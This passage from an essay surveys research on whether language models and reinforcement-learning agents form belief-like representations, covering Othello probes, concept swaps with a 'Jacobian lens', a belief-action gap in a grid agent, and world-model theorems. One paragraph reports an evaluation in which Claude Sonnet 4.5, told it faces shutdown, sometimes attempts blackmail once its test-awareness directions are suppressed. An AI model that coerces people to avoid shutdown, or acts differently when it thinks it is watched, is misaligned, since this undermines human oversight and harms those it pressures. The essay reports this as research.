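The synthetic documents stated the facts they were meant to implant. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, instead trained models on some effects of a belief and looked for others. They drew on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of how people think, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, people's core beliefs have great response breadth, since a belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and whether they try.

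Wu and colleagues chose six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, a language model wrote roughly 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words that named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one set of reactions at a time.

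They tested the results with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each followed by six replies, one for each of the six beliefs. A model's choice was the reply it gave the highest average probability per token. The main analysis covered the 60 situations that didn't ask for an immediate reaction or a similar response, and instead concerned topics such as coping, memory and the causes of events.

Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training on a belief, they chose its reply 31–41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The models also hadn't just become gloomier or more cheerful, because when they chose a reply with the same tone as their training, it matched the trained belief 46–52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if only tone mattered. The main exception was "unlovable".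 Training on it increased choices of the "worthless" reply more than choices of the "unlovable" one.

The most striking effect was on factual questions, which were not part of the training. In five sets of trained models, the "incapable" versions answered "I don't know" more often than the "capable" ones, by 7 to 16 percentage points. When that wasn't an option, both versions did about equally well. Among questions that both could get right, the "incapable" version said "I don't know" between 2.7 and 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one. The two versions therefore answered differently from the same knowledge, depending on another state that the training had changed. The "incapable" versions were also more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong.

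Only some of the predictions were correct. Models trained to be "worthless" were less likely to state a need of their own, as predicted, but the "unlovable" models showed no clear pattern of behaviour. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, contrary to prediction.

What the models learned is also uncertain. Those trained on their own reactions changed their judgements about themselves and about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training, by similar amounts. When Wu and colleagues corrected for how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, the average shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the change in the questionnaire may therefore have been a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation. Training on "incapable" reactions might also have made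 phrases like "I don't know" more likely in general.

Even if the trained state is as broad as Wu and colleagues suggest, it isn't clear that it tracks anything. The "capable" and "incapable" versions had about the same knowledge, so their supposed beliefs didn't reflect a difference in ability. Wu and colleagues didn't test how the models responded to contrary evidence, and they use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses. A state that made a model hesitate whether or not it could answer correctly would be more like timidity than a belief about its abilities. Their experiment is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that those effects come from information about the world.

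### Accurate predictions without a shared structure

Slocum and colleagues' model applied a false law of gravity to several kinds of problem. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a network that predicted planets' movements almost perfectly but had no law of gravity it could apply to anything else. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

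The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, but Newton's laws explained them and applied to other problems as well. To find out whether the network had anything like those laws, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

*m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. The experimenters then used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, and none of them was close to Newton's. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered the correct law from every sample.

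The comparison may be a little unfair, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The planet makes its sun wobble, but the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, and even Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The positions may therefore have contained very little information about the planets' masses. This doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, since the network could calculate the distances from the positions.

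Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test and applied it to Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They trained networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time or more. The researchers then randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small number of labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. A network that relied on the board would give the same label to games that had reached the same position, and often different labels to games that had reached different positions.

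They scored both tendencies on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict Othello moves and was then fine-tuned. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had the same fine-tuning but had never learned to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict moves had not given the network a representation of the board that it could use for a new purpose. In four other types of network, learning to predict moves improved the first score but lowered the second.

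Networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the experimenters fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept little information beyond what it needed to predict moves.

An Othello network of this kind combines information from up to 60 moves, but uses the result mainly to predict the next move. Similarly, the reed warbler combines several cues but uses the result only to judge eggs.

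But fine-tuning may underestimate what a network represents. A network might represent the whole board and still learn the new labels in some easier way, especially from few examples. Vafa and colleagues mention that other researchers have used probes to recover the board from such networks, though that doesn't establish that the networks use it.

### Training for one use or many

The networks that showed little breadth had learned to do only one thing. An Othello network gains nothing in training by distinguishing two boards that allow the same moves. But a language model has to predict recipes, programs, arguments and accounts of what people did next, and the same fact can help with all of them. This plausibly explains why capable language models do better on tests of breadth, and it resembles Sterelny's view that selection favours decoupled representations when an animal can use the same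 information in many ways.

Comparing Othello networks with large language models can't confirm the explanation, because the two differ enormously in size and in many other ways. Slocum and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases is better evidence. They kept the model, the fact and the number of documents the same, and the model used the fact more widely when the documents were more varied.

But variety might work by building many separate connections. Forty thousand documents about baking at 450°F could change how a model writes recipes, programs ovens and estimates repair bills without giving it any single state that represents the temperature. This is less likely if the change transfers to tasks unlike the documents, and if one hidden number predicts many of a strong model's answers, as it does. Still, separate connections that happen to agree could produce both results.

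An experimenter could test this by correcting the false fact in only one kind of task. After implanting the higher temperature, they could fine-tune the model on a few recipes that give 350°F, then ask it again to program the oven and estimate the maintenance budget. If these responses also returned to normal, they probably depended on the same state as the recipes. If they didn't, the responses might still share a state that the fine-tuning left unchanged, because narrow training can teach a model to repeat a fact without using it. Changing the model's activations directly would avoid this problem because it involves no training.

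## Do the representations inside a language model guide what it does?

Editing a network's activations doesn't change its weights, so any new response has to come from connections the network already had. Earlier editing experiments showed that an Othello network uses the board for the task it was trained on. The Othello networks in Vafa and colleagues' experiment, however, made little use of the board when they had to learn a new task.

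### A network that keeps track of a board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing who holds which squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game, without the rules or the state of the board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, they trained another copy without any games that opened on square C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed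 a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of activations, misjudged more than 20% of the squares. Probes with an extra layer misjudged as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

The linear probes probably failed because they had to name colours. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to say whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes succeeded. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *p* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

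colour = *m* × *p*,

where +1 is black and −1 is white. No weighted sum of *m* and *p* can reproduce their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colours from them, even if the network has recorded the owner of every disc.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a board with one disc flipped. At each step they replaced the activations *x* with

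*x*′ = *x* − α × ∂*L*/∂*x*,

where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They edited a chosen layer and every layer after it, because later layers would otherwise have drawn on information about the original board. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board, and concluded that the representation could control the network's output. Nanda and colleagues made a simpler edit, adding a direction to the activations that turned an opponent's disc into the player's own. As Yetman reports, the predicted moves again matched the altered board.

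These edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, but they show only one use, predicting the next move. The network doesn't always need the representation even for that. Late in a game, nearly every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the network then often computes its move before it has computed the state of the board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. So the finding doesn't depend on one network, although the models' task was still to predict moves.

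### Swapping a step the model never states

A model trained on ordinary text can use the same information in many tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for representations available for such use in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. It introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. The method averages this effect over a thousand texts, so the lens picks out words the model is ready to use, including many it never produces.

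One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the experimenters swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model answered 6. As a simplified example of the swap, suppose the two directions are perpendicular and the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant". After the swap, they contain 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else stays the same.

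Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 prompts that required an unstated step. The answer that matched the new step became the model's top prediction in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it contained a little of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

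The swaps also worked on a planned rhyme. Given a line of verse ending in "night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens had already detected "fight" at the start of this second line. When the experimenters replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending influenced the words leading up to it.

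### Are these representations detached?

In Gärdenfors's terms, the model's representation of a spider is cued, because the text has just triggered it by describing a spider without naming it.

The planned rhyme is harder to classify. The model represents "fight" before writing it and chooses earlier words to lead up to it. This resembles planning in Gärdenfors's sense. But "night" has just prompted the rhyme, so the representation counts as cued under his strict definition. The same difficulty arises with a chimpanzee that sees a termite hill and goes off to make a stick.

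In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The lens detected "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". The concept almost never appeared without such an instruction. So the model can represent something unrelated to what it is writing, though here too a recent instruction prompted the representation.

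An ordinary language model computes nothing until it receives some text, so no experiment can remove every recent prompt. It is more useful to ask how many different prompts can evoke the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They averaged the model's activations over prompts that used different clues to point to the same unstated thing, such as China, and asked different questions about it. When they swapped the part of this average that the lens could read for the corresponding part of the average for another thing, the answer changed as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. This part was at most about 15% of the average by variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer in only 28% of prompts, and in 6% when they also stopped the swap from affecting the part the lens could read.

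So the state that guided the answer did not depend on one clue. That makes it more detached than a hen's representation of food that only a cockerel's call can evoke. The fact that different clues activated the same state is also some evidence of robust tracking.

### Is a widely available state a decoupled one?

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations the lens detects have a similar function, because many processes in the network can use them. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

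To test this, the experimenters made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They ran 192 swaps, using 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer that fitted the new concept became the top prediction in 76 of the swaps, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps of countries worked most reliably and swaps of numbers worked poorly, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

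The network's connections also suggest that the information is widely available. In the middle layers, the next layer amplified the lens's directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions.

But availability to many processes isn't enough for a belief-like state, as the example of the hypothetical worm with one touch cell and three fixed reactions showed. Representing France is also different from believing something about France. The lens gives a list of concepts without showing how the model connects them, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. For example, we can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" what the model represents as having eight legs.

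Their experiment with passages in different languages comes closer to testing a belief, because the model can be right or wrong about which language a passage is in. They showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the accompanying question.

| Task | Response without the swap | Response with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Name the language** | Spanish | French |
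| **Name a famous author in the language** | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| **Name the currency used before the euro** | Peseta | Franc |
| **Continue the passage** | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| **Say whether the passage, with a French sentence added, changes language** | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly all the answers that required naming the language or drawing a conclusion from it. It had little effect on how the model continued the passage or whether it detected a change of language. The edited model could therefore call the passage French while continuing it in Spanish, which suggests that the model registers the language in at least two ways.

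The state that changed the answers is a good candidate for a decoupled representation by Sterelny's definition. It tracks a feature of the text, and it doesn't seem to have the function of producing any particular answer. The information that keeps the continuation in Spanish may be much more specialised.

A model can also make specialised information more widely available when a task requires it. When the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke each line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared when the experimenters asked how many characters a line contained. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, and changed the first letter of the number from F to S. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines, so the model didn't need the widely available count for that routine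 task.

None of this yet meets Papineau's criterion, because the questions about Spanish all request correct answers, so the motive stays the same. A better test would ask the model to reply to the author of the Spanish passage in a language the author speaks, and then in one the author probably doesn't. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" should lead the model to use French in the first case and avoid it in the second. If the same edit had both effects, it would be evidence of a state that can serve opposite goals.

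One of the paper's experiments involves something like a motive. The model had chosen option A, and the experimenters told it that the result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to decide whether to repeat the choice. The lens detected words such as "repeat" when the model was told it was happy and "switch" when it was told it was sad, and swapping them reversed the decision. But "switch" represents what to do, so this edit doesn't show that the model keeps facts separate from motives.

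In another experiment, the same set of representations affected both what a model said about its situation and how it acted. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was an email assistant that learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens detected "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for more than two dozen such words. The model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. But the effect on action was small, and the model usually still refused to use blackmail because it was wrong.

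Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest directions that the lens detected at each point in a text, except those for words the model was about to produce. After they did this across many layers, the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it almost completely lost the ability to answer questions that required an unstated step. It also became much worse at solving mathematical problems without written working. The loss was smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the text held results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

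### The belief-action gap

If a model can store intermediate results in text, its actions may depend more on what it has written than on what a probe finds in its activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared the two in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model released in 2025. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid. Before each move it received a text map of the whole grid and was told whether it had the key. It then reasoned in writing and moved one square up, down, left or right. The 200 runs included 3,194 decisions in total.

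Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model registered itself as being, whether it registered having the key, and whether it registered the door as open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible state of the game. The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best available move and the move the model made, judged by these estimated beliefs and values. In symbols,

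gap = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*s*, *a*′)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)],

where *a* is the move the model made, *a*′ ranges over the moves it could have made, and *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*. E is the average over the states the model might be in, weighted by the probabilities from the probes.

Suppose a probe gives an 80% probability that the model represents itself as being in square A and a 20% probability for square B. This example has invented values and only two moves.

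| | Value of moving up | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| **In square A (80%)** | 4 | 1 |
| **In square B (20%)** | 0 | 5 |
| **Expected value** | 3.2 | 1.8 |

If the model moves right, the gap is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. The gap would be the same if the model really were in square B, where moving right is better. The gap measures whether the move fits the model's beliefs and values, even if those beliefs are false.

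An agent that knew which square it was in would move up in A and right in B, for an expected value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2. Knowing its position would therefore raise the expected value by 4.2 − 3.2 = 1.0, which Okcu and colleagues call the value of perfect state information. Adding this to the gap gives a total shortfall of 2.4.

They calculated these quantities before and after the model reasoned. For the first measurement, they made it choose a move without any written reasoning.

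| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief-action gap** | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| **Value of perfect state information** | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| **Total shortfall** | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by 43%, even though the probes became less accurate. On states absent from their training data, their accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key and from 100% to 88.6% for the door. They identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, compared with 2.6% for guessing. The square they rated most likely was within one step of the correct square 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

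So the model's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after it reasoned, with no sign that it represented its position more clearly. But the probes read only the last few words or word fragments before the move. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a language model can retrieve information from its activations for earlier text, so it doesn't have to carry its position forward to those last words. The drop in accuracy may therefore mean only that the information was elsewhere.

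Another problem is that the estimated values may be wrong, which would make even a perfectly consistent agent seem to act against its beliefs. They predicted the model's moves on new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. The smaller gap may therefore partly reflect better estimates of the model's values. But Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two accuracies directly, since the model's moves without reasoning were much less evenly spread over the four directions.

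Okcu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the language model had information about the best moves that it didn't use. In a separate grid with four rooms, they fitted the same kind of value model twice to the same activations, first to predict the language model's own moves and then to predict the best ones. The first fit predicted the language model's moves 45.4% of the time, and the second predicted the best moves 96.0% of the time.

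In three cases, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate test, that the way was blocked. It also sometimes switched from a good move to a worse one while reasoning. In 66 of 161 such switches, it was still right about all six facts the experimenters asked about nearby walls, the key and the door.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. Okcu and colleagues paired the map from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with that reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made on the map.

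Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning could change its choice of move. The experimenters interrupted the reasoning and inserted a statement that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model always switched if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

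Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing the activations for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with those from another decision produced the other decision's move at most 20.8% of the time.

The model's text can affect its move only by changing its activations, so the results do not show that the model acts on its text and ignores its inner representations. Okcu and colleagues edited activations that showed how settled the model was on a move, but not the information about its position, the key or the door, so they did not test whether its beliefs about these things guided its actions. A more direct test would edit the activations to represent that the model has the key, and then check whether it heads for the door.

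Okcu and colleagues similarly caution that their results don't show that the information in the edited activations is unused, because they tested only certain layers, directions and kinds of edit. They also had no edit known to work on this model to confirm that their method could succeed. The probes show what information one can extract, and the values are only inferred from behaviour. They add that the gap by itself doesn't identify the cause of any failure.

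The effect of the transplanted reasoning is compatible with the model acting on beliefs, because a model that accepts a transplanted description of a different position should choose the move that suits that position. But the model didn't treat the text as evidence it could discount, since telling it to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases. The added sentence also gave no information about the walls, the key or the door, so it worked more like an instruction than like evidence about the grid.

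### Representations and dispositions to act

Yetman uses this kind of evidence to argue against the view that language models are just huge look-up tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain the answer to 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them might work it out. Othello-GPT likewise made legal moves in games that began with a move missing from its training.

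Yetman also cites an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then changed all the codes in a systematic way that preserved the relations between colours, so the new pairs were unlikely to be in the model's training data. The model did just as well, at 36%. It scored 13% when they paired codes and names at random.

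One could object that language models store a compressed version of their training text, which lets them produce new sentences without representing anything. Yetman answers that compression may be how a model forms representations, because a network has to keep what many examples have in common to store them in less space. He accepts that language models sometimes work like look-up tables, but denies that they always do.

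Yetman also warns against relying on behaviour alone. Suppose Maha is driving home from work and has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She might use a map in her head, try every street, or follow a rule such as taking every second right turn. If we know only that she arrived, we can't tell which she did.

The swaps in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments are better evidence against a simple table, in which changing one entry would alter only one response. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to several questions. This suggests that the answers depend on a shared state, though the swap failed often enough that other processes must contribute too.

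Yetman leaves open whether such representations are beliefs, and whether they represent the world or only text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) separate whether a language model has inner representations from whether it has dispositions to act. The swaps are good evidence that representations guide a model's answers, but there is less evidence that they reliably guide what it does when it is pursuing a goal.

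When gpt-oss-20b moves into a wall that it can correctly report, it uses information about the wall to answer a question but not to choose a move. If this happened regularly, the information would look specialised for answering questions, and the model would have less response breadth than its answers suggest. Three cases are too few to establish that, and they may be slips, like pressing the button for a lift you know is broken.

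## Do reinforcement-learning agents separate facts from goals?

Okcu and colleagues had to infer what their language model valued from its moves. The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent define its reward, so they can change which outcomes are rewarded without changing the agent's surroundings. This makes it easier to apply Papineau's criterion, which says that a belief-like state leads to different responses depending on the agent's motive.

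### One junction, three designs

Suppose a robot starts each run at a junction. Going left yields food, worth 1 unit of reward, and going right yields water, worth 0.5. After training, the robot always goes left. The designers then reduce the reward for food to 0, just as experimenters devalue a rat's food.

A model-free agent stores the value of each action directly. One common way to learn these values is Q-learning, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains with the following formula. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, the agent adjusts the stored value *Q*(*s*, *a*) in the direction of

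*R* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the situation it has reached, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. An action that leads to a valuable situation thus becomes valuable itself, much as the stone did in Lind's model of the ravens.

At the junction, each run ends with food or water, so the middle term is zero. If the robot closes a fifth of the gap on each run, the value of going left falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41. The robot therefore visits the worthless food four times before it first goes right.

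A model-based agent has a world model, which here is stored information about where each path leads. It stores the value of each outcome separately and combines the two when it has to choose:

value of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome).

Going left is worth 1 × 1 = 1 before the change and 1 × 0 = 0 after it, while going right is still worth 0.5. Once the robot learns that food is now worthless, it goes right on the next run. Balleine's rats similarly had to try a food while hungry before they adjusted to its higher value. The robot must also have attached the value to the food. If it had stored "the left-hand room is worth 1" instead, it could have a perfect map of the building and still go left.

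A goal-conditioned agent receives its current goal as an input. When food becomes worthless, the designers can change the goal to "water", and the agent will also go right at once. It might use one stored layout for both goals, or it might have learned two separate rules, to go left at the junction when the goal is food and to go right there when the goal is water. As with the elephant's list, only a test with a combination of place and goal that was absent from training could distinguish these two possibilities.

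| Design | After food loses its value | Decoupled for Sterelny? | Decoupled for Papineau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-free** | Goes left until it has relearned the value | No | No |
| **Model-based** | Goes right at once | Yes, though with little breadth here | Yes |
| **Goal-conditioned, shared world model** | Goes right when given the goal "water" | Yes, though with little breadth here | Yes |
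| **Goal-conditioned, table of pairs** | Goes right when given the goal "water" | No | Only by the letter of the criterion |

The model-free robot's stored value for going left serves only to determine whether it goes left. The model-based robot's information that food is on the left can send it left when food is valuable and helps send it right when food is worthless. This information satisfies Sterelny's definition, though it guides only two responses. In a larger building, the same kind of information could guide detours, deliveries and escapes.

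Spurrett's model-free animal also registers its own needs. It too could switch at once, but only if it had learned a separate value for each combination of place and need.

### Agency without a world model

An agent that stores only action values may lack belief-like states, but Butlin argues that it can still have goals. He starts from Dretske's theory of agency, which says that a system acts when it has learned to produce a behaviour in response to an inner state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the environment. A bird that learns to eat red pellets is an example of such a system.

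Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also qualifies. It learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and some pattern in its activations presumably correlates with pandas and makes it answer "panda". But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. During training it received the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

The only feedback a reinforcement-learning agent receives is a number after each action, and each action affects what situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to take actions that bring no immediate reward but make later rewards available. Butlin proposes that such a system is an agent because it is sensitive to what its actions lead to in this way. His main example is a network that learned Atari games by Q-learning, using only the screen pixels and the score. It reached human-level performance,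 but it had to learn each game separately and lost its ability to play one when trained on another.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023), he argues that agents which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. The junction example shows why this view is attractive. The model-based robot goes right because the right-hand path leads to water and water is now worth more than food. Each of these considerations corresponds to something stored in the robot, and changing either could change its choice. The model-free robot goes left because going left has been rewarded in the past.

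People often act for reasons without searching, but they still have information that they could use in a search. Someone who has driven the same way to work for years no longer compares routes, though she still takes that road because it is the quickest. If she heard that a bridge on it had closed, she would change her route before reaching the bridge. The model-free robot's stored action values don't give it information that it could use in this way.

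Butlin also defends the view, suggested by research in artificial intelligence, that models are distinguished by their content. The leading proposal among philosophers is that they are distinguished by their format, with a structure that mirrors the structure of what they represent, as a map's does. If Butlin is right, a list containing "left leads to food" and "right leads to water" could be as good a model of the junction as a map. An experimenter who searched a network for something map-like might then miss a model stored in another format.

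### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This applies even to agents built without an explicit world model, many of which perform a wide range of tasks. The result contrasts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an inner model because the world is its own best model.

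The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that at least two actions are available. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes, and that the agent always observes the true state and never chooses at random.

The agent's goals can have several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its maximum failure rate. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

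Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only what the agent would do, given various goals, can then estimate *p* with an error of at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose the floor at the junction is slippery, so that turning left gets the robot to the food only 80% of the time. If the robot can handle goals of 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate of that probability will be within 0.06 of the true value. With goals of 1,001 steps, it will be within 0.02. Even a robot that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals of 1,001 steps gives an estimate within 0.06.

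Richens and colleagues recover the model by using goals that offer a choice between incompatible alternatives. Suppose the robot will try the left turn ten times, returning to the junction after each try. It can aim to reach the food at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen.

If *r* is 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, so the best agent chooses "more than 7". If *r* is 8, the chance of more than eight is only 38%, so it chooses "at most 8". The switch between 7 and 8 suggests that eight successes in ten are typical, so the estimate is about 0.8. More tries give a finer estimate. A less reliable agent may switch a little too early or too late.

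However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, no procedure can extract even partial information about the probabilities from its choices, even if it is optimal. To reach the food in one move, a robot only has to know which action is most likely to get it there, not whether that action works 80% of the time or 30%.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they failed completely at some goals at every length tested. The recovered models were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

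*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. An agent that randomises must still learn about its environment, though the guaranteed estimate is less accurate and the proof requires a failure rate below one half.

### Does a recoverable model have to be a stored one?

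Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also note that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

A table could encode a model without storing one separately. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. If the recovery method needs 50 either-or goals for each transition, it could recover an accurate model from a table of 100,000 first actions. No entry would represent the probability of reaching the food. An agent that achieved the goals could also be a table, but a larger one, because its later moves would depend on the results of earlier tries.

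However, a complete list would be too large to store, like the mechanical elephant's table. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals with *n* steps grows doubly exponentially with *n*, and even the smaller set of goals that he uses grows exponentially. An agent that handled a large and unfamiliar sample of these goals would therefore almost certainly be reusing information. The theorem alone is compatible with a table, but together with the limits on storage it is good evidence of a shared world model.

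An experimenter could test for shared information by drying the floor, so that a left turn always reaches the food, and letting the robot discover this while pursuing one goal. If the robot stored the probability separately, one correction could change its choices for every other goal that involved the left turn. If it had a table, those choices would stay the same until it relearned each one.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain the evolution of intelligence without invoking social complexity. A lone animal that had to succeed at simple navigation tasks on its first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it, would already need a world model. This challenges Sterelny's view that social life favoured decoupled representations. But the original theorem applies to an agent that always observes the true state, in what Sterelny would call a perfectly transparent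 environment, so it leaves out the problem of robust tracking. It also assumes that the agent has a wide range of goals, which an evolutionary account has to explain. Living among others is one possible reason for an animal to have so many.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

We have to look inside an agent to find out what it stores. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps. The agent had no explicit world model, but it could process each position three times before moving and carried activations over from one step to the next.

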